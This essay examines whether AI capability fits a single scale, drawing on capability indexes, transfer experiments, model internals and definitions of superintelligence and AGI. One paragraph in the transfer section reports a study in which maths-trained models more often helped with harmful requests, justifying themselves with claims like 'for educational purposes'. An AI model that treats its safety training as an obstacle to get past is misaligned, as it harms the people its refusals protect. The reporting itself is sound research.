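The index ranks models more reliably than it measures the gaps between them. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where 130 is higher than 115 but we can't say that the difference is the same amount of intelligence as the difference between 85 and 100. The size of each gap on the index depends on the curve the equation assumes, and other curves can fit the scores about equally well.

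The essay also suggests that what the index measures may have changed over time. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, at about the same time as many new benchmarks for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. Adding tests of what new models do best would shift the scale towards their strengths and make progress seem faster. The author admits that the evidence is inconclusive. METR's time horizons also began to grow faster around then, but its later tasks may have favoured reasoning models too.

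### Adding people to the scale

All these studies compare models with other models. An invented example shows what can happen when people take the same tests:

| | Visual puzzles | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 50% |
| Model B | 40% | 70% |
| Model C | 60% | 90% |
| A typical person | 95% | 25% |

Among the models, scores on the two tests correlate perfectly, so a single number is enough to rank them. With the person included, the correlation falls to −0.40. A single number for the person's capability would have to be higher than model C's to explain the puzzle score and lower than model A's to explain the science score. Making either test harder or easier wouldn't resolve this conflict, because it would lower or raise everyone's score on that test.

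Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in benchmarks such as ARC-AGI, but skilled non-specialists scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly worse than guessing. The best model in the same data scored 94.6%.

In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published an extended version of the index to deal with this problem. It treated nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as extra test-takers, and it replaced the single scale with four. Each test-taker has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark draws on them to different degrees, *a*₁ to *a*₄:

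expected score = *c* + (1 − *c*) × σ(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + *a*₃θ₃ + *a*₄θ₄ − *d*)

Here *d* is the difficulty, *c* is the score from guessing, and σ is the same S-shaped curve Epoch uses. Because the formula adds the abilities, a strength can make up for a weakness. Kovacs and Conway's theory of human test scores multiplies them instead, so one weak ability limits the score even when the others are strong. The lab tried a version that multiplies, but the calculation did not converge.

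The lab named the four axes after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles, such as ARC-AGI | Probably above the average person, but below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology questions | Above all nine groups |
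| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as those in the Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older quizzes, such as OpenBookQA | Below people, but no leading model took these tests |

The axis names are broader than the benchmarks can support. Every model since 2023 scored higher on the science axis than every group of people, including the committees of experts, though the 2023 models were certainly not better scientists than the experts. The lab thinks this axis mostly rewards remembering facts from across a whole field. On one set of chemistry questions, specialists scored 43% and the best model scored 81%.

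The "fluid intelligence" axis may partly measure how well models process images. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models Raven's matrices, a test of fluid intelligence in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern, both as pictures and in a version written in letters and symbols. People averaged 81% on the pictures in an earlier study, but nine volunteers averaged 43% on the multiple-choice written version. Models scored higher on the written version than on the pictures, and the best ones matched or beat the volunteers on it, so changing a test's format can reverse whether people or models do better.

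They found a similar reversal in a memory game, where players search boxes for hidden tokens and try not to look in the same place twice. People mainly struggled to remember where they had looked, and they were almost perfect when they had a record of their moves. Several models had a complete record and still scored close to zero on the hardest picture version. Adding a written description that contained no new information raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99.

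Haznitrama and colleagues also checked whether models and people found the same versions of the tests hard. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people about as closely as people matched one another. For the other eight models, the agreement was close to zero or negative. The experiment included only eleven people, but it suggests that models differ from people in more than how high they score on a human scale. The essay on the index makes the same point by describing humans from a bat's perspective, as having "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar".

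When the lab left some scores out of the calculation, four axes predicted them much better than one did, so a single scale for people and models seems clearly inadequate. It is less certain that there are exactly four axes. The lab had only 6% of the possible scores, or about six per test-taker, and many different sets of abilities could explain so few results. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation found different axes.

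The lab therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every axis, and committees at least as good as their members. It also assumed that each new model in a series would probably improve on the last, though the data could outweigh this assumption. The axes then matched across runs, but four of the ten runs still put the human groups in different places. In those four, the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence but about to overtake even the committees of experts on agentic tasks.

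The lab's forecasts depend heavily on which runs are right. In most runs, models would match an expert on fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and surpass committees of experts on agentic tasks by the middle of that year. These results also predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The first assumption is reasonable for forecasting, but it limits what we can learn about people from the model. The lab required experts to be at least as good as generalists on all four axes, and that requirement tends to make human abilities rise together in the model. The model is therefore better evidence that people and machines have different profiles than evidence of how many abilities either has.

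## Does getting better at one task make an AI better at others?

Scores on different benchmarks rise together, but we can't learn why from the scores alone. To find out whether one ability improves another, researchers can train a model on one kind of task and test it on the rest. If training on algebra makes a model better at chemistry, an effect researchers call transfer, the two must have something in common.

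Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham, describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. All the scores still rise, because customers want models that can do many things and developers do the work for each ability.

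### The Claudiness component

Burnham found a small clue in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second component, after the large general one, gave positive weights to tests of office work and computer use, such as 0.42 for a simulated workplace called The Agent Company, and negative weights to tests of vision and the hardest FrontierMath problems. Burnham couldn't tell what explained this pattern until a colleague recognized it as Claude's. The five models that scored highest on the component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's.

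Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models were less exceptional at maths. In a purely deep world, that work would have raised a single ability and made the models just as exceptional at both. But Burnham considers this weak evidence for the contingent world. The second component was barely larger than those he found in random data of the same shape, and he had to estimate many missing scores. A small second component is also compatible with a large shared ability.

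The pattern has partly lasted. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude models were still better at software than their general scores predicted, but the maths scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. Anthropic may have worked harder on the models' maths, or their other training may have started to improve their maths too. Only an experiment could distinguish between these explanations.

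### Training on maths alone

Developers have two main ways to train a model further on maths. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions, word by word. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and is rewarded for the successful ones.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 reasoning models and found that most of those that did well at maths had not become better at other things. Since the models differed in many ways, they also ran a controlled experiment, training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, including its long reasoning, and another got rewards for correct answers. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

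| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Conversational questions (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

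Reinforcement learning on maths improved all six scores, while imitation made three of them worse. Huan and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning starts from what the model already writes and so changes the model less. On maths questions, the model's internal activity shifted by 8.5 on their scale after reinforcement learning and by 19.2 after imitation. But on tasks that need little reasoning, the shifts were almost the same (36.9 and 38.2), so the size of the shift doesn't explain why only imitation badly damaged the model's ability to follow instructions.

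Some of the large gain in planning may also come from the model learning to answer in the expected form. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Ziheng Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, scored 54.3% on ACPBench, not 10.7%. The model had learned to predict text but not to behave like a chatbot, so its score may depend heavily on how a test asks for the answer.

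This matters for the way Huan and colleagues measured transfer. Their index is

(average proportional gain on other tasks ÷ average proportional gain on maths) × 100.

Relative to its starting scores, the model trained by reinforcement learning improved on other reasoning tasks by 35% in science, 37% in programming, 7% on medical questions and 511% in planning. Planning accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the sum of these gains. If the starting score for planning had been 54.3, its gain would have been only about 20%. The improvements in science and programming are better evidence of transfer.

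Imitation may also transfer better than this experiment suggests. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) got similarly poor results when the model trained on about 20,000 maths solutions once. When they repeated the material eight times, many scores on other tasks fell at first, then recovered and passed their starting points. The programming score eventually rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, and the instruction-following score from 64.2% to 68.9%. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) likewise attributes poor transfer to the choice of training data, not to imitation itself.

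Ren and colleagues then replaced the maths problems with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 20 from 4, 7 and 8 by multiplying 4 by 7 and subtracting 8. Practising Countdown raised the same model's score on competition maths from 14.7% to 41.7%, on science from 44.1% to 53.0%, and on programming from 37.5% to 43.8%.

Countdown contains no chemistry, so the model must have learned something more general. Ren and colleagues suggest that it learned procedures such as checking an answer and going back after a dead end. These procedures are among the best candidates for a real common cause of performance across tasks, but they seem to help little when a model doesn't know enough. After training on the same game, InternLM2.5-20B, which started with weaker reasoning scores, gained less than one point on a standard maths test.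 When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen models of four sizes on maths, the largest improved broadly and the smallest barely improved.

After the maths training, models also became more likely to help with harmful requests. They wrote justifications such as "for educational purposes" in 67% of their responses to these requests, up from 6%. Ren and colleagues suspect that a model that has learned to persist through obstacles may treat its safety training as another obstacle.

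### Some domains need their own training

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one of six domains at a time. The models improved at maths, programming and science even when the training examples came from another domain. They improved at logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do and answering questions about tables mainly when they were trained on that same kind of task.

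The difference can be large, as it was on zebra puzzles, which involve working out from clues who lives in which house. Two 32-billion-parameter models that other teams had trained with a focus on maths scored about 1%. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues trained a model from the same starting point on all six domains, and it scored 45%. One of the maths-focused models still beat the broader model at both maths and science.

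Yang, Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base (*When Domains Interact*, 2026). They trained it on 5,000 examples from one of four domains and tested it on all four. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Maths | Science | Puzzles | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 25.7 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 26.7 | 12.8 |
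| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 3.4 | 76.6 |

In a deep world, any training that raised the shared ability would improve performance on every task, while in a contingent world the model would improve only on what it had practised. Training on logic produced 94% of the gain in maths that training on maths did, which suggests a deep world. But training on maths produced only 12% of the gain in logic that training on logic did, which suggests a contingent one.

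The science column is harder to interpret. The test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score 25%, yet the untrained model scored only about 10%. It must often have failed to give a usable answer. Training on maths raised the score to 20%, which is still worse than guessing and is weak evidence that the model understood more science.

Both teams suspect that the differences come from the text the models first learned from, which probably contained a lot of maths and relatively few logic puzzles. If so, almost any practice at reasoning can bring out the maths a model already knows, but the model still has to learn how to solve the puzzles. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that even reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests improved models' maths nearly as much as training on maths did. Training on maths helped much less with chat requests. To get better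 at open-ended requests, models needed rewards for the quality of their answers, which fits AI's slow progress on work that needs judgment.

Training a model on one task can also make it worse at another. Yang and colleagues found that a model scored 38% on science after science training, but 25% if it then trained on maths. When it trained on maths first and science second, it scored 41% on science. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues found that training only on harder maths problems raised competition maths scores by about six points but lowered simple programming scores by nine.

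### Why the same training helps and harms

Ziheng Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results by separating the choice of a strategy from carrying it out. In their model, reinforcement learning makes strategies that worked in training more likely and the rest less likely. In the limiting case, the chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new task is

*P*(favoured and works) / *P*(favoured),

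with both probabilities taken from before training.

Suppose a model uses algebra 30% of the time, works backwards 20% of the time, and tries every possibility 50% of the time. Suppose maths training then eliminates the third strategy and keeps the other two in the same proportion. The model now uses algebra 0.3/0.5 = 60% of the time and works backwards 40% of the time. If it carries out each strategy correctly, its success rate on a new task that only algebra can solve rises from 30% to 60%. On a task that requires trying every possibility, its success rate falls from 50% to zero.

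Real training doesn't go that far. Ziheng Cheng and colleagues had a Qwen model answer 240 questions sixteen times each, both before and after maths training. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the original model hadn't used in its sixteen tries at that question, but sixteen tries are too few to tell whether the strategy was new or just rare.

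The effect of the same training also depended on the model. Maths training raised Qwen's planning score from 54% to 66% but lowered that of Google's Gemma from 69% to 65%. On a tool-use test, Qwen's score fell from 31% to 23% and Gemma's rose from 43% to 53%. However, Gemma's maths score on the 2024 competition problems rose only from 25.9% to 28.4%, so there may have been little new ability to transfer.

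### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, but the Chinese company DeepSeek has published a test on one with 671 billion. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company generated 1,827 artificial environments, each with its own tools and tasks. In one, the model had to plan a three-day trip without repeating a restaurant, on a meal budget that depended on the price of the hotel.

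Reinforcement learning on these tasks alone improved the model's scores on three tool-use benchmarks that weren't part of the training, so its skill with tools transferred to unfamiliar ones. A version whose reinforcement learning covered only programming and web search did not improve on those benchmarks. The two versions also differed in some earlier training, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled.

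*ROSS* (2026) reports somewhat broader transfer in a 35-billion-parameter model that had already been trained extensively. Further maths training improved its programming and its ability to follow instructions, and raised its tool-use score by 1.5 points. Further programming training raised the tool-use score by about 3 points but left maths roughly unchanged. These gains are much smaller than those in the experiments that started from untrained models, perhaps because this model had already learned the expected answer formats and the more general procedures.

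These results make it unlikely that transfer disappears in larger models, but they don't show how strong it is in the best ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published comparable experiments on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Shared and separate parts inside models

Researchers can also disable parts of a model and see which abilities suffer, much as neuroscientists learn from brain injuries. In one example from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model explained what heat does to a rubber band. When researchers disabled its language units, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. Disabling its physical-reasoning units instead produced grammatical sentences with the wrong physics.

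Deduction also depends on a few identifiable parts of a model. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) studied attention heads, the components that pick out relevant earlier words. Removing a small number of these heads cut the models' accuracy on artificial logic problems almost to zero. The models still produced text that looked like step-by-step reasoning, but the steps were wrong. Removing only the heads for one part of the reasoning process had little effect on general-knowledge scores in two models and a larger effect in two others.

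Other parts seem to serve several abilities. In *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), researchers took 20 models and disabled units that were active when the models worked out what someone believed. The models got worse at this and also at pragmatics, the ability to understand what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, such as when a friend says "it's cold in here" and wants you to close the window. Their scores on basic language tests did not fall, so the models seem to use partly different parts to understand a sentence and to understand what the speaker intends by it.

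But the labels on such units may be wrong. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested 16 models and found that disabling "maths" units often harmed social reasoning more than disabling "social" units. Sometimes disabling the least active units did the most damage. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes language processing as spread widely through the network, even though damage can cause very specific errors.

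These experiments count against a single mechanism that produces every answer, but they don't rule out shared mechanisms. They also can't show whether one skill helped another develop. Van der Maas and colleagues noted the same limit in the evidence from brain damage.

### Specialist systems and specialist training

The history of language technology seems at first to be evidence for the deep world. Developers used to build separate systems for jobs such as translating text or answering questions about it. Then models that had only learned to predict web text began to outperform many of these specialised systems. Burnham gives this as an example of AI looking deep, and contrasts it with AlphaGo, which played only Go.

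The web contains translations, summaries and millions of answered questions. A model that learns to predict this text practises many tasks at once, even if nobody planned it. The success of these models shows that one network and one training method can produce many skills, but it is weaker evidence that each skill improved the others.

Developers' current spending points the other way. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists about 85,000 training tasks for agents, mostly in programming and search, and reports that reinforcement learning cost over 10% as much as the original training. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists in six domains, including maths, programming and web search. For the company's next model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a specialist for each domain and then combining them by distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce what others write. *A Formula-Driven Survey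 and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used more than ten of these specialists and that several other developers do something similar.

If training on maths improved everything equally, DeepSeek would have little reason to train more than ten teacher models. The fact that it did is good evidence that transfer is incomplete, but it doesn't show that transfer is weak. A company would still pay for programming data if maths training supplied only half of the improvement in programming that its customers wanted.

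DeepSeek's results also cast some doubt on the claim by Goldfeder and colleagues that a generalist must lose to specialists. The combined version of DeepSeek-V3.2 was only slightly worse than the separate specialists, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues similarly found that a model trained on all six domains generally matched or beat models trained on one, when each domain contributed the same number of examples. Even if each ability needs its own training, one network can apparently learn several with little loss of performance.

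More varied training may also increase transfer. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 20,000 programming problems of one type with training on 20,000 spread over four types, such as working out a program's output or finding inputs that break it. The mixture produced better maths scores. In *EnvFactory* (2026), models got better at unfamiliar tool-use tasks as the number of training environments rose from 50 to 75 and then 85. The last increase helped less, but it added only ten environments, so it is weak evidence about whether the benefits of variety run out.

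The evidence fits a world between the two Burnham describes. Models learn some procedures that help with many tasks, but they also need knowledge and strategies specific to each domain. Burnham points out that developers have to pay for every improvement in the contingent parts of that world. Scores can keep rising in every domain as long as companies can afford the data and computing power.

### A task nobody has trained on

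The two hypotheses predict different results on a completely new kind of task. In a deep world, a model's general score should predict its result on the new task about as well as it predicts results on familiar ones, and better models should do better without extra work. In a contingent world, the general score should be almost useless for predicting the result, and even the best models should do poorly until somebody trains them for the task.

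Burnham suggests looking for such a task but sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure that a task is unusual. Tests that the best models fail also get more attention than tests they do well on, so the best-known tests may exaggerate how badly models handle new tasks.

A careful test might deal with most of this as follows:

1. Invent the rules after the models have finished training, have a program generate the questions and answers, and keep them private.
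2. Write a matching version with familiar rules, so that a model's trouble with the new rules doesn't get confused with trouble reading the question.
3. Choose the task before anyone sees how models do on it, and publish the result either way.
4. Compare models of similar age and size, so that general progress over time doesn't produce the correlation.
5. Train copies of one model on different unrelated skills and check which copies improve at the new task.

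The last step is the most informative because it changes one thing at a time, but only people who can train a model can do it. They would also have to give the untrained copy practice with the answer format, or they could mistake better formatting for better reasoning.

*Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) comes fairly close to the first two steps. It replaces familiar logical operators, such as "and" and "or", with invented ones, such as BLIF and TARN, and gives the model their definitions. The leading models stayed nearly perfect on chains of ten operations. They could answer questions about familiar operators almost immediately but had to work through the invented ones step by step. A model with a general ability to follow new rules should perform this way. However, the invented operators belong to ordinary true-or-false logic, which models have seen many times, so we can't infer from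 these results how they would cope with rules of an unfamiliar kind.

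## Does superintelligence require a single scale of intelligence?

Training an AI on one skill improves some of its other skills but not all, so a machine could become far better than people at mathematics and stay worse at something else. Kelly argues that we can't call such a machine "smarter than humans", because there is no single scale on which to compare it with us. But the best-known definitions of superintelligence mostly compare machines with people one domain at a time.

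### What the definitions compare

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine would have to write better proofs than the best mathematician, better novels than the best novelist, and so on. This definition doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, because it compares the machine with people separately in each activity.

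The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word "superintelligence" with his 2014 book of that name. He defined it as a mind that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". Unlike Good's definition, his allows a few exceptions, and it doesn't specify which domains are of interest.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), which over 71,000 people have signed, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together, which is a much higher standard. A machine might outperform every individual mathematician and still prove less in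 a year than the whole profession.

Bostrom also described three forms that superintelligence could take: speed, collective and quality. The table compares them with the definitions.

| Definition or form | What it compares | Does it need a single quantity? |
|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Every intellectual activity, against the cleverest people | No |
| Bostrom's general definition | Virtually all domains of interest, against humans | No, but somebody has to choose the domains |
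| Speed superintelligence | How quickly a system does what a human mind can do | No, a clock is enough |
| Collective superintelligence | What many smaller minds achieve together in many general domains | No |
| Quality superintelligence | How much cleverer a mind is than a human one, apart from speed | It seems to, unless we list what the mind can do that people can't |
| The 2025 statement | Essentially all cognitive tasks, against all humans | No |

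Bostrom relies on a single scale more heavily when he describes how AI might develop than when he defines superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a passage in which a machine reaches rough parity with a human, later matches the combined intellect of humanity, and finally goes far beyond it. Two systems with different strengths can be at parity only if both can be measured on the same scale. A graph of intelligence growing exponentially also needs a quantity for its vertical axis. If there is no such quantity, these forecasts need restating, but Bostrom's definition still makes sense.

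### Kelly's objection and the centre fielder

Kelly's argument has three steps:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions.
2. Things with many dimensions can't be ranked.
3. Therefore "smarter than humans" has no meaning.

In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis, Kelly lists eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. He writes that if intelligence were one dimension, we should be able to rank them, but we have no evidence of such a ranking. The magazine adds that dogs read human tone and gesture in ways that chimpanzees can't, while crows use tools in ways that dogs can't. It concludes that asking which of the three is most intelligent is "not really a meaningful question".

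The first step is at least partly right, since even people who believe in *g* usually accept narrower abilities too. The second step is wrong. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives a counterexample from baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, hit accurately and hit with power. These are different skills, but every major league centre fielder is better than the post's author at all of them. So we can rank the professionals above the author without deciding whether running matters more than throwing.

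This relation is called dominance. One system dominates another if it is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. Neither dogs nor crows dominate the other, so Kelly may be right that we can't rank them, but that doesn't mean no two minds can be ranked.

A commenter on the post objected that we know the component skills of a centre fielder much better than those of intelligence. That's fair, because we can't check that a machine is better at everything without a list of what "everything" includes. But the objection is about how to apply the comparison, while Kelly claimed that the comparison is meaningless.

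### Ranking with and without weights

An invented example shows when we need weights and when we don't. A person and two AI systems take tests in three domains:

| | Maths | Programming | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| System A | 95 | 90 | 40 |
| System B | 95 | 90 | 70 |

System B dominates the human, so it comes out ahead whatever weights we choose. System A doesn't, so its rank depends on how much judgment counts. Let *w* be the share of the weight that goes to judgment, with the rest divided equally between maths and programming. A's average is then

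92.5(1 − *w*) + 40*w* = 92.5 − 52.5*w*.

The human's average is always 60, so A ranks higher when *w* is below 32.5/52.5, or about 62%. Dividing the remaining weight unequally changes this threshold only slightly, to between 60% and 64%. With equal weights for the three domains, A scores 75. A therefore ranks above the human under a wide range of weights, even though it doesn't dominate.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a page on their book's website. They write that if one sibling is better at composing music and the other at writing novels, it may be hard to say who is smarter. But if one is better at a single thing and the other at "two thousand things", they think it is silly to insist that the two are equally smart.

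But the number of skills we count depends on how we divide them. A calculator is better than us at two thousand multiplication problems, but we wouldn't count those as two thousand skills. Yudkowsky and Soares make a better argument on the same page, that predicting AI's effects doesn't require a general ranking. It is enough to know whether machines will surpass people at skills of great practical importance.

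The 62% figure also depends on how the tests are marked. If the examiners marked bad judgment more harshly, A's judgment score might fall from 40 to 10 while the human's stayed at 60. A would then rank above the human only if judgment carried less than about 39% of the weight, although neither had changed. B would still dominate under any marking scheme that gave better answers higher marks.

But dominance depends on how finely we divide the domains. B's 70 for judgment might be the average of 95 for judging experiments and 45 for judging people. If the human would score 60 on both, B no longer dominates. Given a long enough list of tasks, almost any system will be worse than a person at something. If a machine had a 99% chance of beating people at each of 1,000 unrelated tasks, its chance of beating them at all 1,000 would be about 1 in 23,000. It would still win at 990 on average, which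 is presumably why Bostrom wrote "virtually all".

Dominance is also weaker than superintelligence in one respect. B is only slightly better than the human at judgment, but Bostrom's definition requires it to be greatly better. Deciding what counts as "greatly" requires a measure within each domain, such as a chess rating or the number of serious bugs left in a program, but the measures don't have to share a unit.

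### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a stronger version of Kelly's objection. They reject any single score for intelligence because they think there is no neutral way to list all possible goals and environments or to weight them. People also do well in only a few environments. We would fail at nearly all our plans in the deep sea or the centre of a star, and we can't sense electric fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation.

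Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human minds "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence". The more closely something resembles us, the more familiar its intelligence is, so a dog's is more familiar than an octopus's. A strange intelligence combines superhuman abilities with surprising failures, sometimes within one domain. For example, some image-recognition programs make absurd mistakes when somebody alters a picture in ways that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that such mistakes don't prove a lack of general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it.

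This argument supports two conclusions, one much stronger than the other. The stronger is that machines can become superhuman without first becoming humanlike. Suppose System A gradually improves its judgment until it becomes System B. Its profile changes from (95, 90, 40) to (95, 90, 70) without ever coming close to the human's (60, 60, 60). Chilson and Schwitzgebel credit the philosopher Susan Schneider with the warning that people who expect humanlike AI to come first could be caught off guard. According to the CITP post, if machine intelligence stays multi-dimensional, machines will also surpass us gradually, in one dimension after another, rather than on a single date.

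Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that superintelligence, meaning a machine that outperforms people in virtually all intellectual tasks, is unlikely. They think "hyperintelligence" is much more likely. Schneider uses this term for a broader category that includes both superintelligences and "savant systems", which are superhuman at some things and deficient at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture from the brain.

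People may well keep a few lasting advantages, but machines could still be better in *virtually* all domains. To rule out superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, the advantages would have to be numerous or important. A difference in design doesn't guarantee such advantages. Chess programs work very differently from human players, and even the best players can no longer compete with them. But a different design sometimes does leave people an advantage, as with Go programs, which kept a weakness that amateurs could exploit.

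Their point about weights is also less damaging when we have a particular purpose. A government worried about cyberattacks doesn't need a neutral list of every possible task, which may not exist anyway. Choosing domains because people care about them is human-centred, but that seems appropriate when the question is what machines might do to people.

### The AGI score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure how close AI was to human level by averaging scores on ten abilities. They defined AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and took most of the abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. The tasks are often simple, such as recalling a story after a delay or comparing two numbers quickly. Each ability is worth ten percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

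| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

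GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and higher on seven, so it dominated GPT-4 at this level of detail. We can therefore tell that GPT-5 was the better model without using the total score.

The totals depend on the weights. If storing memories counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 51%. If only maths counted, it would be 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the total could mislead, because a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia if it scored zero on storing memories. They recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

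Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strengths compensate for weaknesses. He replaces it with a family of averages:

AGI*ₚ* = ((*s*₁*ᵖ* + … + *sₙᵖ*)/*n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *sₙ* are the scores. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more, and when *p* is very negative, the result is close to the lowest score. When *p* is 0, Fourati uses the geometric mean. He averages the results for *p* between −1 and 1, which reduces GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% (its total in an earlier version of the table) to 24%.

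Fourati is right that a serious gap can matter more than an average suggests, but his figure of 24% depends heavily on how he handles GPT-5's zero for storing memories. That zero would make the result zero whenever *p* was zero or negative, so he replaces it with a tiny positive number. If he had used 1% instead, GPT-5 would have scored about 36%. He also notes that versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because there is no reason to expect percentages on such different tests to match.

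Penalising gaps doesn't always change the ranking, either. System A ranks above the human for every value of *p* that Fourati uses. At the strictest value, it scores about 64 and the human scores 60.

The AGI score also limits compensation in a way that Fourati's criticism doesn't account for. Each ability has a maximum of ten points, so a model can't make up for poor memory by being superhuman at maths. If we capped the scores in the invented example at the human level of 60, System A would get 60, 60 and 40, and the human would rank higher under any weights that counted judgment at all. The cap makes the score useful for finding gaps, but the score can't measure superintelligence because a model that had just reached human level in every ability would get the same 100% as one far beyond it.

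*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, approves of the fixed list of ten abilities because it prevents a system from qualifying by doing well on only a favourable subset. But the review notes that the definition leaves out autonomous action and doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. A model could therefore get a perfect score without being able to run a project by itself.

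The published AGI scores are out of date. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish them still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI's index covers newer models, with GPT-4 at 126 and Claude Fable 5 at 162, but those numbers can't be converted into AGI scores.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) wrote that the score suggested AI was already halfway to AGI. Adam Khoja, who helped create the score, later gave a 50% chance that a model would reach at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. But earning about half the points doesn't necessarily mean that half the work is done. One new method for storing memories might add ten points at once, or the last few points might take longer than all the others.

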